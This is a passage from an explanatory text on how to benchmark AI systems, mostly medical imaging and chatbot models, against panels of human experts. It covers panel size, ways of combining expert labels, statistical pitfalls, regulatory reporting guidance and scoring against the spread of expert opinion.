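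All of this depends on the question having one right answer. When the three psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, their disagreement did not prove that any of them was wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logic cannot establish whether a correct answer exists, so the evaluator has to decide that using knowledge of the field.

### How many experts should judge each case

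A panel of three or five experts can agree by chance even when the profession is divided, and so can HealthBench's pairs of graders. If 80% of radiologists would call a heart enlarged, five chosen at random will all call it enlarged 33% of the time. If the profession is evenly divided, three radiologists will still be unanimous one time in four, and five will be unanimous one time in sixteen.

Evenly divided cases can be common. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a large pool of raters judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. About a quarter of the conversations received between 15 and 25 votes on each side. If only three to five people had rated each one, as is usual, much of that disagreement would have gone unnoticed.

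The majority view on a small panel can also differ from the majority view in the profession. When 60% of a profession favours an answer, most members of a randomly chosen panel will favour it 68% of the time if the panel has five members, and 85% of the time if it has 25. When 90% favour it, a panel of five will have a majority for it 99% of the time. Extra experts therefore help most on the cases that divide the profession, and an evaluator could save money by adding them only where the first few disagree. Giving more weight to the more reliable members, as the Dawid–Skene method does, can also improve a small panel's answers.

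With a fixed budget, however, collecting more ratings per case means rating fewer cases. Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (2026) by simulating two AI models, one worse than the other by a known amount. They based the simulated human ratings on real datasets covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They varied the number of cases from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per case from 1 to 500 to see which combinations reliably revealed the worse model.

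In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, report that the usual one to five raters per case were often too few, and that reliable results often needed more than ten. The best way to divide the budget depended on the score. Adding cases generally helped more than adding raters when the score was agreement with the majority label, but more raters per case worked better when the score compared the AI's answers with the full distribution of human opinion. A comment that 6 out of 10 people call toxic has the same majority label as one that 9 out of 10 call toxic, so only the second kind of score distinguishes them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* notes that the distribution-based score also needed the smallest total budget.

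That budget could be modest, since for every dataset Pandita and colleagues found at least one score for which 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough, almost always with more than ten raters per case. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an earlier study, seems to conflict with this, because it found that rating *n* documents once each ranked AI systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. But its aim was a stable ranking, which a mistaken rating on one document affects little if there are many others.

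The figure of ten should not become a rule for expert panels. The simulations drew on judgments about matters such as offensiveness, on which people may disagree more than radiologists do about a collapsed lung, and ten specialists cost far more than ten crowdworkers. A mixed design may be more practical. A hospital that can afford 1,000 readings could have three radiologists read each of 200 scans and twenty read each of 20 others. The 200 scans would give a reasonably stable overall score, and the other 20 would show how evenly radiologists are split.

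### Mean, median or best expert

The number of experts matters differently when the AI is compared with them, because the evaluator must reduce their scores to one figure. Suppose five experts take a test and score 60, 65, 70, 85 and 95. Their median is 70, their mean is 75 and their best score is 95. An AI that scores 73 is above the median, below the mean and far below the best. The evaluator could truthfully report that the AI outperformed most of the experts or that it fell short of their average.

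The median expert score shows whether the AI outperforms at least half of the group. The mean is more useful to a hospital that assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, since it gives the average quality of care those patients would receive. The best score shows whether the AI can do something that none of the experts managed. A team can also compare the AI with the experts' combined judgment, as in forecasting, where people sometimes pool their predictions.

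The best score tends to rise as the evaluator recruits more people, even if they are no more skilled. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of two will average about 81, the best of five about 87 and the best of twenty about 94. The mean and median become more precise as the group grows, but they don't tend to rise.

*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. It compares models with this baseline mainly by a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same results with less than half the computing time. The comparison favoured the humans because it set their best attempt at each task against an average of the model's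 six, so the result is strong evidence that Opus 5.5 outperforms a typical expert on these tasks. A model with a multiplier slightly below 1 might also outperform a typical expert, but a comparison with the best human attempts cannot show this.

*TasteVal* had 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task, and their performance varied widely. A different group of experts might have produced a noticeably different baseline. The confidence interval does not fully reflect this uncertainty, because *TasteVal* resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human attempts on each task fixed.

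*STREAM (ChemBio)* leaves the choice of figure to the evaluator but asks for a reason. Besides details of who took part, it asks for:

- a measure of uncertainty for the human score
- any difference between the human test and the AI's, such as giving people only the questions in their specialty
- the time people had, the time they actually spent and the resources they could use
- how the evaluator motivated them, and any signs that they did not try hard
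- the level of agreement between graders, if humans marked the answers

The items about effort matter because tired or poorly paid experts score lower, which makes an AI look better than it is. An evaluator who uses no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. Developers were not reporting all of this when the standard appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found that the reports gave many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few.

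### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Developers sometimes report that their AI showed "no statistically significant difference" from experts. This means only that the data do not rule out a true difference of zero. In a small test, the data may not rule out a large difference either.

Suppose experts get 18 out of 20 cases right and an AI gets 15 right on a separate, similar set of 20. The gap is 15 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the AI's favour to 38 in the experts'. The difference is not statistically significant, but the AI could easily be much worse than the experts. If both kept the same success rates over 200 cases each, the interval would run from about 8 to 22 points in the experts' favour, and the difference would be statistically significant.

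In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. That interval is consistent with Opus 4.8 needing the same computing time as the experts, more than twice as much, or little more than half as much. The result therefore doesn't justify reporting that Opus 4.8 matched the experts or that it fell short of them.

To support a claim of equality, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If experts and an AI both get 90% of cases right, each needs to answer about 280 separate cases before the interval narrows to 5 percentage points either side of zero.

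More cases cannot make up for too few experts. CheXpert's three comparator radiologists found an average of 68% of the enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly), with a standard deviation of 19 points, while Gemini 3 found 78%. Although each radiologist read 500 films, a conventional 95% interval for the average radiologist, based on only three people, would run from roughly 20% to 100%.

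## Combining expert opinions into one answer

To mark an AI right or wrong on each case, an evaluator must combine the experts' opinions into one reference answer. The method can change the AI's score considerably. Suppose an AI judges the heart correctly on 90% of X-rays, each radiologist does so on 70%, and they all make mistakes independently. The AI will match one radiologist's answers on 66% of X-rays and the majority answer of five radiologists on 77%.

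### A single expert

In the cheapest method, one expert reads every case and the evaluator treats the expert's answers as correct. This assumes the expert rarely makes mistakes and judges borderline cases as most colleagues would.

When one expert sets the baseline, the usual failure is that this person's habits become the standard. If a radiologist calls a heart enlarged at 48% of the chest's width, and most colleagues use 50% as the cutoff, an AI that follows the colleagues will be marked wrong on every heart in between. Adding more X-rays will not help, because the same radiologist will read those too. No one will notice the problem, because there is no second reading for comparison.

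How much this matters depends on the question. When Duggan and colleagues compared individual radiologists, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51 for enlarged hearts but only 0.18 for nodules, small round spots that can be tumours. An evaluator who can afford only one expert should at least have a second one reread a random sample to see how often a different expert would have changed the answer.

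### Majority vote

In a majority vote, an odd number of experts judge each case separately and the most common answer wins. The argument for voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one member.

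Take five experts who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four experts are right. With a panel of eleven, the majority would be right 92% of the time. But if each expert is right less than half the time, a larger panel makes the majority less accurate. When each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of eleven 25%.

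Independence here means that, for any given true answer, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Experts who learned from the same teacher may not be independent. If all five always gave the same answer, the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one expert, because voting cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares.

Experts who didn't share a teacher can still make the same mistakes, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose the five experts are each right 90% of the time on the easier 60% of X-rays and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 70%. Voting raises their accuracy to 99% on the easy X-rays but lowers it to 32% on the hard ones, so the majority is right 72% of the time overall. That is a gain of 2 points, compared with 14 if every X-ray were equally hard.

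Majority voting also works badly when a finding is easy to miss. Suppose each of three radiologists spots a faint rib fracture 40% of the time and wrongly reports one on 5% of healthy X-rays. At least two will spot the fracture only 35% of the time. An alternative is to record a fracture if any of the three reports one, a rule that Duggan and colleagues call maximum sensitivity. This finds 78% of the fractures but raises the false alarm rate on healthy X-rays from 0.7% to 14%. The rule makes sense when experts often overlook a finding and rarely report it when it isn't there.

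### A senior tie-breaker

Many studies start with two experts and use their answer when they agree. When they disagree, a third expert, usually more senior, decides. This assumes that the third expert is better at the difficult cases and that the first two are right when they agree.

If the first two are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will agree on the right answer in 49% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 9% and split in the other 42%. With a tie-breaker who is right on a share *s* of the split cases, the final answers are right on a share

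0.49 + 0.42*s*

A tie-breaker who is also right 70% of the time brings accuracy to 78%, the same as a majority of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. Using a tie-breaker saves labour because the third expert reads only those cases, which are 42% of the total. A tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time brings accuracy to 87%, while one who is right half the time brings it to 70%, no better than a single expert.

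This method is weak because the adjudicator adds only one more opinion. Senior specialists aren't necessarily more accurate, and one who is right on 90% of ordinary cases may do much worse on cases that split two colleagues. In this example, one person decides the reference answer for 42% of cases, including nearly all the borderline ones, so an AI's score on those cases measures how well it agrees with that person. Having a second adjudicator rule on the same cases without seeing the first one's decisions would show how much the reference answers depend on who adjudicates. Neither adjudicator would correct the 9% of cases on which the first two experts agreed and were wrong.

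Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, compared an AI with emergency doctors at recognising STEMI, a type of heart attack, from the heart's electrical trace. Five emergency specialists voted on each trace, and a cardiologist ruled where there was no majority. But five votes on a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so on the main question the cardiologist would have had nothing to settle unless somebody abstained. The cardiologist also reread a random sample of traces that the majority had called negative, which was more useful because it could catch mistakes that a tie-breaker never sees.

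The AI found 96.7% of the heart attacks in the reference standard, and the emergency doctors found 68.3%. Choi and colleagues also describe a different procedure, in which two physicians reviewed every trace and a third, senior reviewer settled their disagreements. It is unclear which procedure produced the reference standard used for these figures.

### Discussion to consensus

Experts can also talk through their disagreements until they settle on one answer. This assumes that the experts with the best evidence will persuade the rest, which sometimes happens. In the study by Duggan and colleagues, a majority vote would have labeled the heart on one X-ray normal, but the dissenting radiologist measured its width against the chest and convinced the others.

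Discussion can also produce conformity, which Jafari and colleagues feared would happen among their psychiatrists. A junior doctor may defer to a professor, or two people may give way because three others disagree. If the minority always gives way, discussion yields the same answers as a majority vote, but the record shows five votes to none where the experts had split three to two. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often the minority's answer prevails.

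Measuring how much experts disagreed requires a record of what they thought before they talked. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025) had five clinicians discuss 110 photographs of mouths until they agreed unanimously on each one. The team did not keep the individual ratings. ChatGPT-4o matched the agreed diagnosis on 85 of the 100 photographs that showed a lesion, but without those ratings we can't tell whether the clinicians had found the other 15 obvious or had argued over them. Vaira and colleagues write that agreement statistics did not apply because each photograph had a single consensus label, but the statistics would have applied to the clinicians' first opinions.

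To limit conformity, Duggan and colleagues had their radiologists discuss each X-ray through written comments on a website, in a random order in each round and without knowing who their colleagues were. This removes the influence of rank and forceful personalities, but not the pressure to agree with a majority, because each radiologist could still see when the other two disagreed with them.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

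A majority vote counts every expert equally, even if one is much better than the others. Suppose two experts who are each right 60% of the time say that a heart is enlarged, and a third who is right 90% of the time says it is normal. Assume that each expert is equally accurate on enlarged and normal hearts, and that the two answers were equally likely before anyone looked.

If the heart is enlarged, the first two are right and the third is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it is normal, the first two are wrong and the third is right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability that the heart is enlarged is therefore

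0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20

The majority said yes, but the better answer is no. It would take six experts of 60% accuracy to outweigh the one of 90%.

This calculation multiplies the experts' probabilities together, so it is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. It also needs their accuracies. The safest source is a set of cases with known answers, such as X-rays of patients who also had an ultrasound scan. When no such set exists, evaluators can use a model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the answers and the experts' error rates together:

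1. Start with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each case.
2. Treat those answers as correct and estimate each expert's error rates, usually with separate rates for missing a finding and for reporting one that is not there. Estimate how common the finding is as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every case, as in the example above.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

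For example, radiologists A, B and C read 100 X-rays, half of which show an enlarged heart, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. All three agree on 45 X-rays. A disagrees with the other two on 13, B on 21 and C on 21. If the majority is taken as correct, A is right on 87% of the X-rays and B and C on 79% each. At those rates, B and C have a 68% chance of being right when they outvote A. Repeating the steps moves A's estimated accuracy to 90% and the others' to 70%. The chance that B and C are right when they outvote A then falls to 38%, so the method uses A's answer on those 13 X-rays.

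The method can estimate each expert's accuracy without knowing any of the true answers by comparing how often the experts agree. A agrees with each colleague on 66 X-rays, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If their mistakes are independent, the expert who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Here the method follows A on every X-ray. If the estimates are correct, its answers are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote. But it now uses only one expert's answers instead of three, so its accuracy depends heavily on having identified the right expert.

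The method most often fails when the experts' mistakes are not independent. If B had copied C, the two would agree on everything, and the method would rate both as always right and A as the weak reader. Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that an expert's error rates are the same on easy and hard cases. It needs at least three experts, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is better.

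The method also assumes that each case has a right answer. If applied to the three psychiatrists' scores for chatbot replies, it would treat Rater C's strict view of disclosure as frequent error and give Rater C little influence.

### A test of the methods on 1,100 chest X-rays

Duggan and colleagues made the classic comparison of individual reading, voting and discussion. They collected 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India, about 500 of them probably abnormal according to the original reports. Nine radiologists certified in the United States looked for six findings. They were split into groups of four and five, and three randomly chosen members of each group read each X-ray on their own. The three then discussed any disagreements, with no contact between the groups.

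Each X-ray therefore had six readers and two separate panels. This made it possible to measure whether a second panel using the same method would reach the same answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two sides for each method:

| Finding | One reader per side | Majority of three | Any one of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
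| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting beat individual reading for all six findings. Discussion then helped substantially with two of them, fractures and edema. For enlarged hearts, cloudy areas and collapsed lungs, discussion changed alpha by 0.02 or less, which is too little to matter.

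Fractures show why the cause of a disagreement matters. Radiologists disagreed about them almost entirely because some had overlooked a faint break. Once a colleague pointed it out, the others nearly always accepted it, even when they had been in the majority, so deference to the majority can't easily explain why they changed their minds. But discussion was unnecessary, because simply recording a fracture whenever at least one reader saw it gave an alpha of 0.75.

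With edema, the radiologists saw the same faint markings but differed over whether they were serious enough to count. Discussion seems to have helped them settle on a common cutoff. One of the two panels withdrew the positive label from 33 of the 116 cases it had first called positive. Even so, with an alpha of 0.44, the answer still depends heavily on which panel an evaluator recruits.

Agreement on nodules fell after discussion, partly because of how the team counted the answers. Radiologists could mark a possible nodule as "uncertain", which the analysis counted as "present". One panel chose "uncertain" more often than the other, so a panel that had become more cautious appeared to find more nodules.

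The study's most important result is that much of the consensus was specific to the panel that reached it. Within two rounds, the radiologists had resolved 88% of the disagreements inside their own panels. If they had done so by finding the truth, the two panels should have moved closer together, but for collapsed lungs they did not, and alpha stayed at 0.51. After discussion, one panel still reported every finding except fractures on 25 to 66 more X-rays than the other did. Most evaluations have only one panel, so they could not detect this.

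Duggan and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the finding:

- for things that readers overlook, such as fractures, accept any one reader's report
- for questions of degree, such as edema or an enlarged heart, define the cutoff carefully and have the panel discuss disagreements
- for questions about what a visible patch is, take a majority vote or obtain another type of scan.

The first recommendation is well supported for fractures, and an evaluator can apply it using only existing votes. The second has weaker support for enlarged hearts, where discussion raised alpha by only 0.02 over a simple vote. A written cutoff might help more than discussion did, though the study did not test one.

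### Reproducible answers and correct answers

All the figures in that table measure whether a second panel would give the same answers, not whether those answers are right. Two panels that agree might both be wrong, so checking their answers requires an outside test.

Adding experts to a panel can make its answers more reproducible but less accurate. Two experts who are each right 40% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 52% of yes-or-no questions. Two panels of 101 such experts, each deciding by majority vote, will agree about 96% of the time, but each panel will be right on only about 2% of the questions. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude the larger panels were more accurate.

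A rule for combining opinions can also increase agreement between panels by changing what the label means. Labeling a fracture whenever at least one reader reported it gave the most reproducible labels, but some of those fractures may have been shadows that both panels mistook for fractures. An AI that correctly ignored such a shadow would be marked wrong. Checking the labels against later CT scans, where patients had them, could show how often this happens, even with only a few dozen patients.

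In the heart attack study, the five specialists saw only the electrical trace, not the patient's symptoms, blood tests or eventual diagnosis. Their majority answer may be a good record of what the trace shows, but a trace can miss a blocked artery or suggest one that is not there. Choi and colleagues also recorded patients' final diagnoses. Comparing the panel's answers with those diagnoses would have helped show whether the AI was finding heart attacks or only matching specialists who read traces. The treating doctors, unlike the AI, could use the patient's symptoms. If the symptoms led them to a correct diagnosis that the trace did not support, that diagnosis would have counted as an error under the reference standard.

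### How developers of eye-screening AI set the answers

For a picture of current practice, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the published evidence for 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye. All 36 had approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had tested the products' diagnostic accuracy on 167 datasets:

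| Experts who labelled the dataset | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not stated | 54 | 32% |

So at most a little over half of the datasets had the three experts that a majority vote or Dawid and Skene's model needs. The actual share is probably lower, since it would be that high only if every study that didn't report its number of experts had used at least three.

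When experts disagreed, some teams held a discussion, some took a majority vote and some asked a senior clinician to decide. Others passed the image from one expert to the next until everyone agreed. Published accounts described the experts for 84% of the datasets, but often gave only a profession or a phrase such as "experienced graders". That makes it hard to judge whether a tie-breaker was any better than the people they overruled. Two products' scores are also hard to compare, because a difference of a few points could come from how each team settled disagreements.

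Some teams with a single expert asked for a second opinion only where the AI disagreed with that expert. This can only raise the AI's score. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 images and the expert on 90, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 74 images, including 2 on which both are wrong. An adjudicator who is always right will side with the AI on 8 of the remaining 26, raising its score from 74 to 82. An adjudicator who tosses a coin will side with it on about 13, raising its score to 87. The worse adjudicator gives the AI the higher score, and neither adjudicator sees the 2 shared mistakes. To avoid this, the team could also send the adjudicator a random sample of the images on which the AI and the expert agreed, without revealing which images are in dispute.

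Ong and colleagues advise researchers to use more graders with more experience and an unbiased way of settling disputes, though they acknowledge that this costs money. Reporting how the panel worked costs little, but even the number of graders was unreported for a third of the datasets.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, would require fuller reporting than most of these studies provided. It asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did when it gave an unclear result or none. If clinicians supplied the answers, the manufacturer should also report:

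- the protocol the clinicians followed and the patient data they saw
- how many clinicians took part, and their qualifications
- what information the manufacturer withheld from them to keep their judgments unbiased
- how the manufacturer combined their answers or settled disagreements
- how much the clinicians differed from each other, or from themselves on a second reading, and whether such variation is normal for the task.

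The last item matters most for a divided panel. The consensus in the study of mouth photographs could not meet it because no individual ratings survive. The list includes the number of clinicians but sets no minimum, and it does not favour any method of combining their answers. That flexibility is reasonable, given how much the results for fractures and nodules differed in the chest X-ray study, but it lets manufacturers choose the method that makes their device look best. They could avoid suspicion of doing so by choosing the method before they see the AI's results.

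These are recommendations, and they are not yet final. In October 2026 the agency listed finishing the guidance among its top priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In its final 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas, the FDA already asks manufacturers to explain how they handled inconsistencies between the clinicians who set the answers and, where appropriate, to include the uncertainty in those answers in their confidence intervals. One way to do this with a panel of five is to rescore the device against each of the ten possible panels of three. If its accuracy ranges from 78% to 88%, a single figure of 84% with a margin of error based only on the number of patients would be misleadingly precise.

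Chatbots and other generative systems pose a further difficulty because their free-text answers may have no single correct version to vote on. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, the paper suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a qualified panel or "a median clinician in practice". Under its proposals, experts independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer would judge the answers, and any AI model used as a judge would be expected to be equally independent. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early comments, not draft or final guidance.

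The two proposed comparisons could lead to opposite verdicts. If each clinician is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. A device that is right 77% of the time would then be more accurate than the median clinician but less accurate than the majority vote.

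## Scoring an AI against the whole spread of opinion

Reducing expert opinions to one label hides how far the experts disagreed, because a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to none. A soft label records the share of experts who gave each answer. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart and two see a normal one, the soft label is 60% "enlarged" and 40% "normal", and the evaluator scores the AI against both shares. This helps most on very divided cases, where Elangovan and colleagues warn that an expert may match the majority label no more often than someone answering at random.

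### How the scoring works

Suppose one AI states a 60% probability that the heart is enlarged and another states 100%. To score them, the evaluator can use the Brier score (squared error), with the answer of a randomly chosen radiologist, 1 for yes or 0 for no, in place of the outcome. The expected scores are

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0 − 1)² = 0.40

The first AI wins with the lower score. Scoring against the majority label would reverse the order:

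| Probability the AI states | Error against the majority label | Expected error against a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

In general, if a share *p* of the experts say yes and the AI states *q*, the expected error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term comes from the experts' disagreement, and no AI can reduce it. Subtracting it leaves 0 for the first AI and 0.16 for the second, and makes scores from easy and divided test sets easier to compare.

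Squaring the error keeps an AI from improving its score by exaggerating. With the plain difference, the AI that states 60% would have an expected error of 0.48, while the one that states 100% would have 0.40. Logarithmic scores also favor stating the true share, but they penalize certainty far more heavily. An AI that states 100% gets an infinitely bad score if a single expert disagrees.

A small panel gives a rough soft label. If 60% of the profession would say yes, an AI that states exactly 60% will still have an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048 when scored against the vote shares of randomly chosen five-member panels. With twenty experts per panel, the error falls to 0.012.

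*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that scoring against probabilistic labels often changes which model performs best. It recommends publishing these scores alongside the ordinary scores and commenting on any change in rank. If the scoring rule stays the same, any such change must come from cases where experts disagree, because probabilistic and majority labels are identical when experts are unanimous.

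### Predicting the experts and treating the patient

The main objection to soft labels is that they reward an AI for predicting what experts will say, but a doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient. Suppose a doctor considers a missed disease four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the doctor takes the AIs' figures as probabilities of disease, answers of 60% and 100% lead to the same decision, even though they score differently. When one expert in five says yes, AIs that answer 15% and 25% get equal scores but lead to opposite decisions.

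The share of experts who say yes is also different from the probability of disease. If five radiologists each think there is a 60% chance of disease and all answer "yes", the soft label is 100%. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article on diagnosing endometriosis, proposes labels that give the likelihood of disease, but one of its examples instead gives the spread of three radiologists' opinions about an ultrasound sign. To obtain likelihoods, an evaluator would have to ask each radiologist for a probability and compare the answers with later findings.

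The objection shows that a good score against soft labels is not enough evidence that an AI makes good decisions. The score is still useful if the AI's job is to pick out cases for a second opinion, since a hospital then wants to know where its doctors would disagree. For an AI that recommends treatment, the evaluator could ask each expert which options would be acceptable, and score the AI by the share of experts who accept its choice. An expert who prefers treatment but would also accept waiting then counts in favour of both.

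### Ranked diagnoses of skin conditions

Dermatologists often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions they suspect, so an evaluator cannot simply count votes. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied how to score AI programs against such lists. The programs had to choose among 419 possible skin conditions based on photographs taken with consumer cameras.

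An existing method turns dermatologists' ranked lists of conditions into shares by giving a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. Suppose one dermatologist lists hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), melanoma (a skin cancer) and an ordinary mole, in that order. A second lists only hemangioma and a third lists only melanoma. Hemangioma gets 2 points, melanoma 1.5 and the mole 0.33, which become shares of 52%, 39% and 9%. Earlier evaluations then treated the top condition as the only correct answer, so an AI could get full marks here without mentioning melanoma.

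Shares based on a few dermatologists are uncertain, so Stutz and colleagues used statistical models to generate 1,000 plausible sets of shares for each case. The sets vary more if the evaluator assumes the dermatologists are less reliable. A program's accuracy on a case is the proportion of sets whose top condition is among the program's three suggestions.

In one case reviewed by six dermatologists, the leading candidates were hemangioma and melanoma. One program suggested hemangioma but not melanoma, while another suggested both. Both programs were right when hemangioma was the only accepted answer. Across the plausible sets, the first program's accuracy was 70% under one statistical model and 52% under another, while the second's was 100% and 99%.

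At least a quarter of all cases had significant uncertainty about which condition should rank first. With assumed reliability held at a medium level, overall accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets. The single-answer method typically overestimated accuracy. When programs had to name the whole top two or three, their accuracy fell much further and their ranking changed.

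The 4-point range depends on a single assumed level of reliability, which Stutz and colleagues treated as an adjustable setting because it is hard to measure. A different assumption could make the range wider or narrower. A 2-point lead between two programs can still be solid if the same program leads in nearly all of the 1,000 sets, so evaluators should compare programs within each set.

Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. "Accuracy on high-risk cases" is therefore hard to define, because it is unclear which cases count as high-risk. Two dermatologists who informally reviewed the least certain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. Adding more readers would therefore have given a better estimate of the disagreement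 without removing it.

Ignoring disagreement among experts can also make an AI's stated confidence misleading. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) examined AI systems that list enough possible diagnoses to include the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers used voted labels to calibrate the lists to a rate of 72%, but the lists fell short of that rate by an average of 10% when compared with the experts' own diagnoses.

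### The alternative annotator test

An evaluator can use every expert's answers without building a soft label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether an AI could take the place of one member of a panel. Their test needs at least three experts, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough:

1. Leave one expert out.
2. On each case, measure how closely the AI and the excluded expert each match the remaining experts. For yes-or-no answers, use the share who gave the same answer. For numerical scores, use the typical distance from theirs.
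3. Count how often the AI does at least as well as the excluded expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a tolerance from the expert's rate, then test whether the AI's rate is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat with each expert left out, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

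The tolerance reflects how much cheaper and faster the AI is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the AI is compared with experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose the AI does at least as well as an expert on 70% of cases, and the expert does at least as well as the AI on 80%. The AI is worse by 10 percentage points, but it will still win if there are enough cases, because the gap is smaller than the tolerance of 0.2.

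The choice of tolerance can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four AI models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a tolerance above 0.3. Below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset. Their rule of thumb also gives an AI the most leeway when it replaces experts, though mistakes in expert work may have the worst consequences. They do say that the consequences of mistakes can influence the choice, and they set the tolerance at zero to test whether an AI outperforms people.

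Although the test uses every expert's answers, Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI can't do better than always giving the panel's majority answer. For example, if a panel splits three to two in favour of yes, an AI that says yes does at least as well as every expert. When a yes voter is left out, the AI and that expert each match two of the remaining four. When a no voter is left out, the AI matches three of the remaining four and the expert matches one.

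For numerical scores, no answer can beat the panel's average. An AI that gave each chatbot reply the average of the three psychiatrists' scores would never have lost to any of them, even where that average matched none of their approaches to care. Passing therefore shows that an AI is close to the centre of a panel's opinion, but not that it can reproduce the range of opinion or recognise a well-founded minority view.

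For subjective tasks such as spotting offensive language, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority opinions or to more sensitive annotators. The evaluator then has to decide openly whose opinion counts. Jury learning involves the same decision, since the evaluator chooses the jury whose verdict it predicts. So do legal tests that accept a practice followed by a respectable minority.

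Ties can also let a useless AI pass. In one set of ratings of how faithful summaries were to their source, the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of items. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that always answered 5 would pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rarer answers, which would expose it.

Inconsistent experts make any difference harder to detect, so a good AI may fail because there are too few cases. But they are also easier to beat, so a developer could recruit weak experts on purpose. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report how well the experts agreed and, if agreement was low, to use a small tolerance and more cases.

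The test requires a record of which expert gave which answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to grade. Because of how the public dataset stored the diagnoses, the study had to reconstruct each dermatologist's list and could use only 78 cases. These had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the 240 excluded cases, so the comparison mostly covered harder cases.

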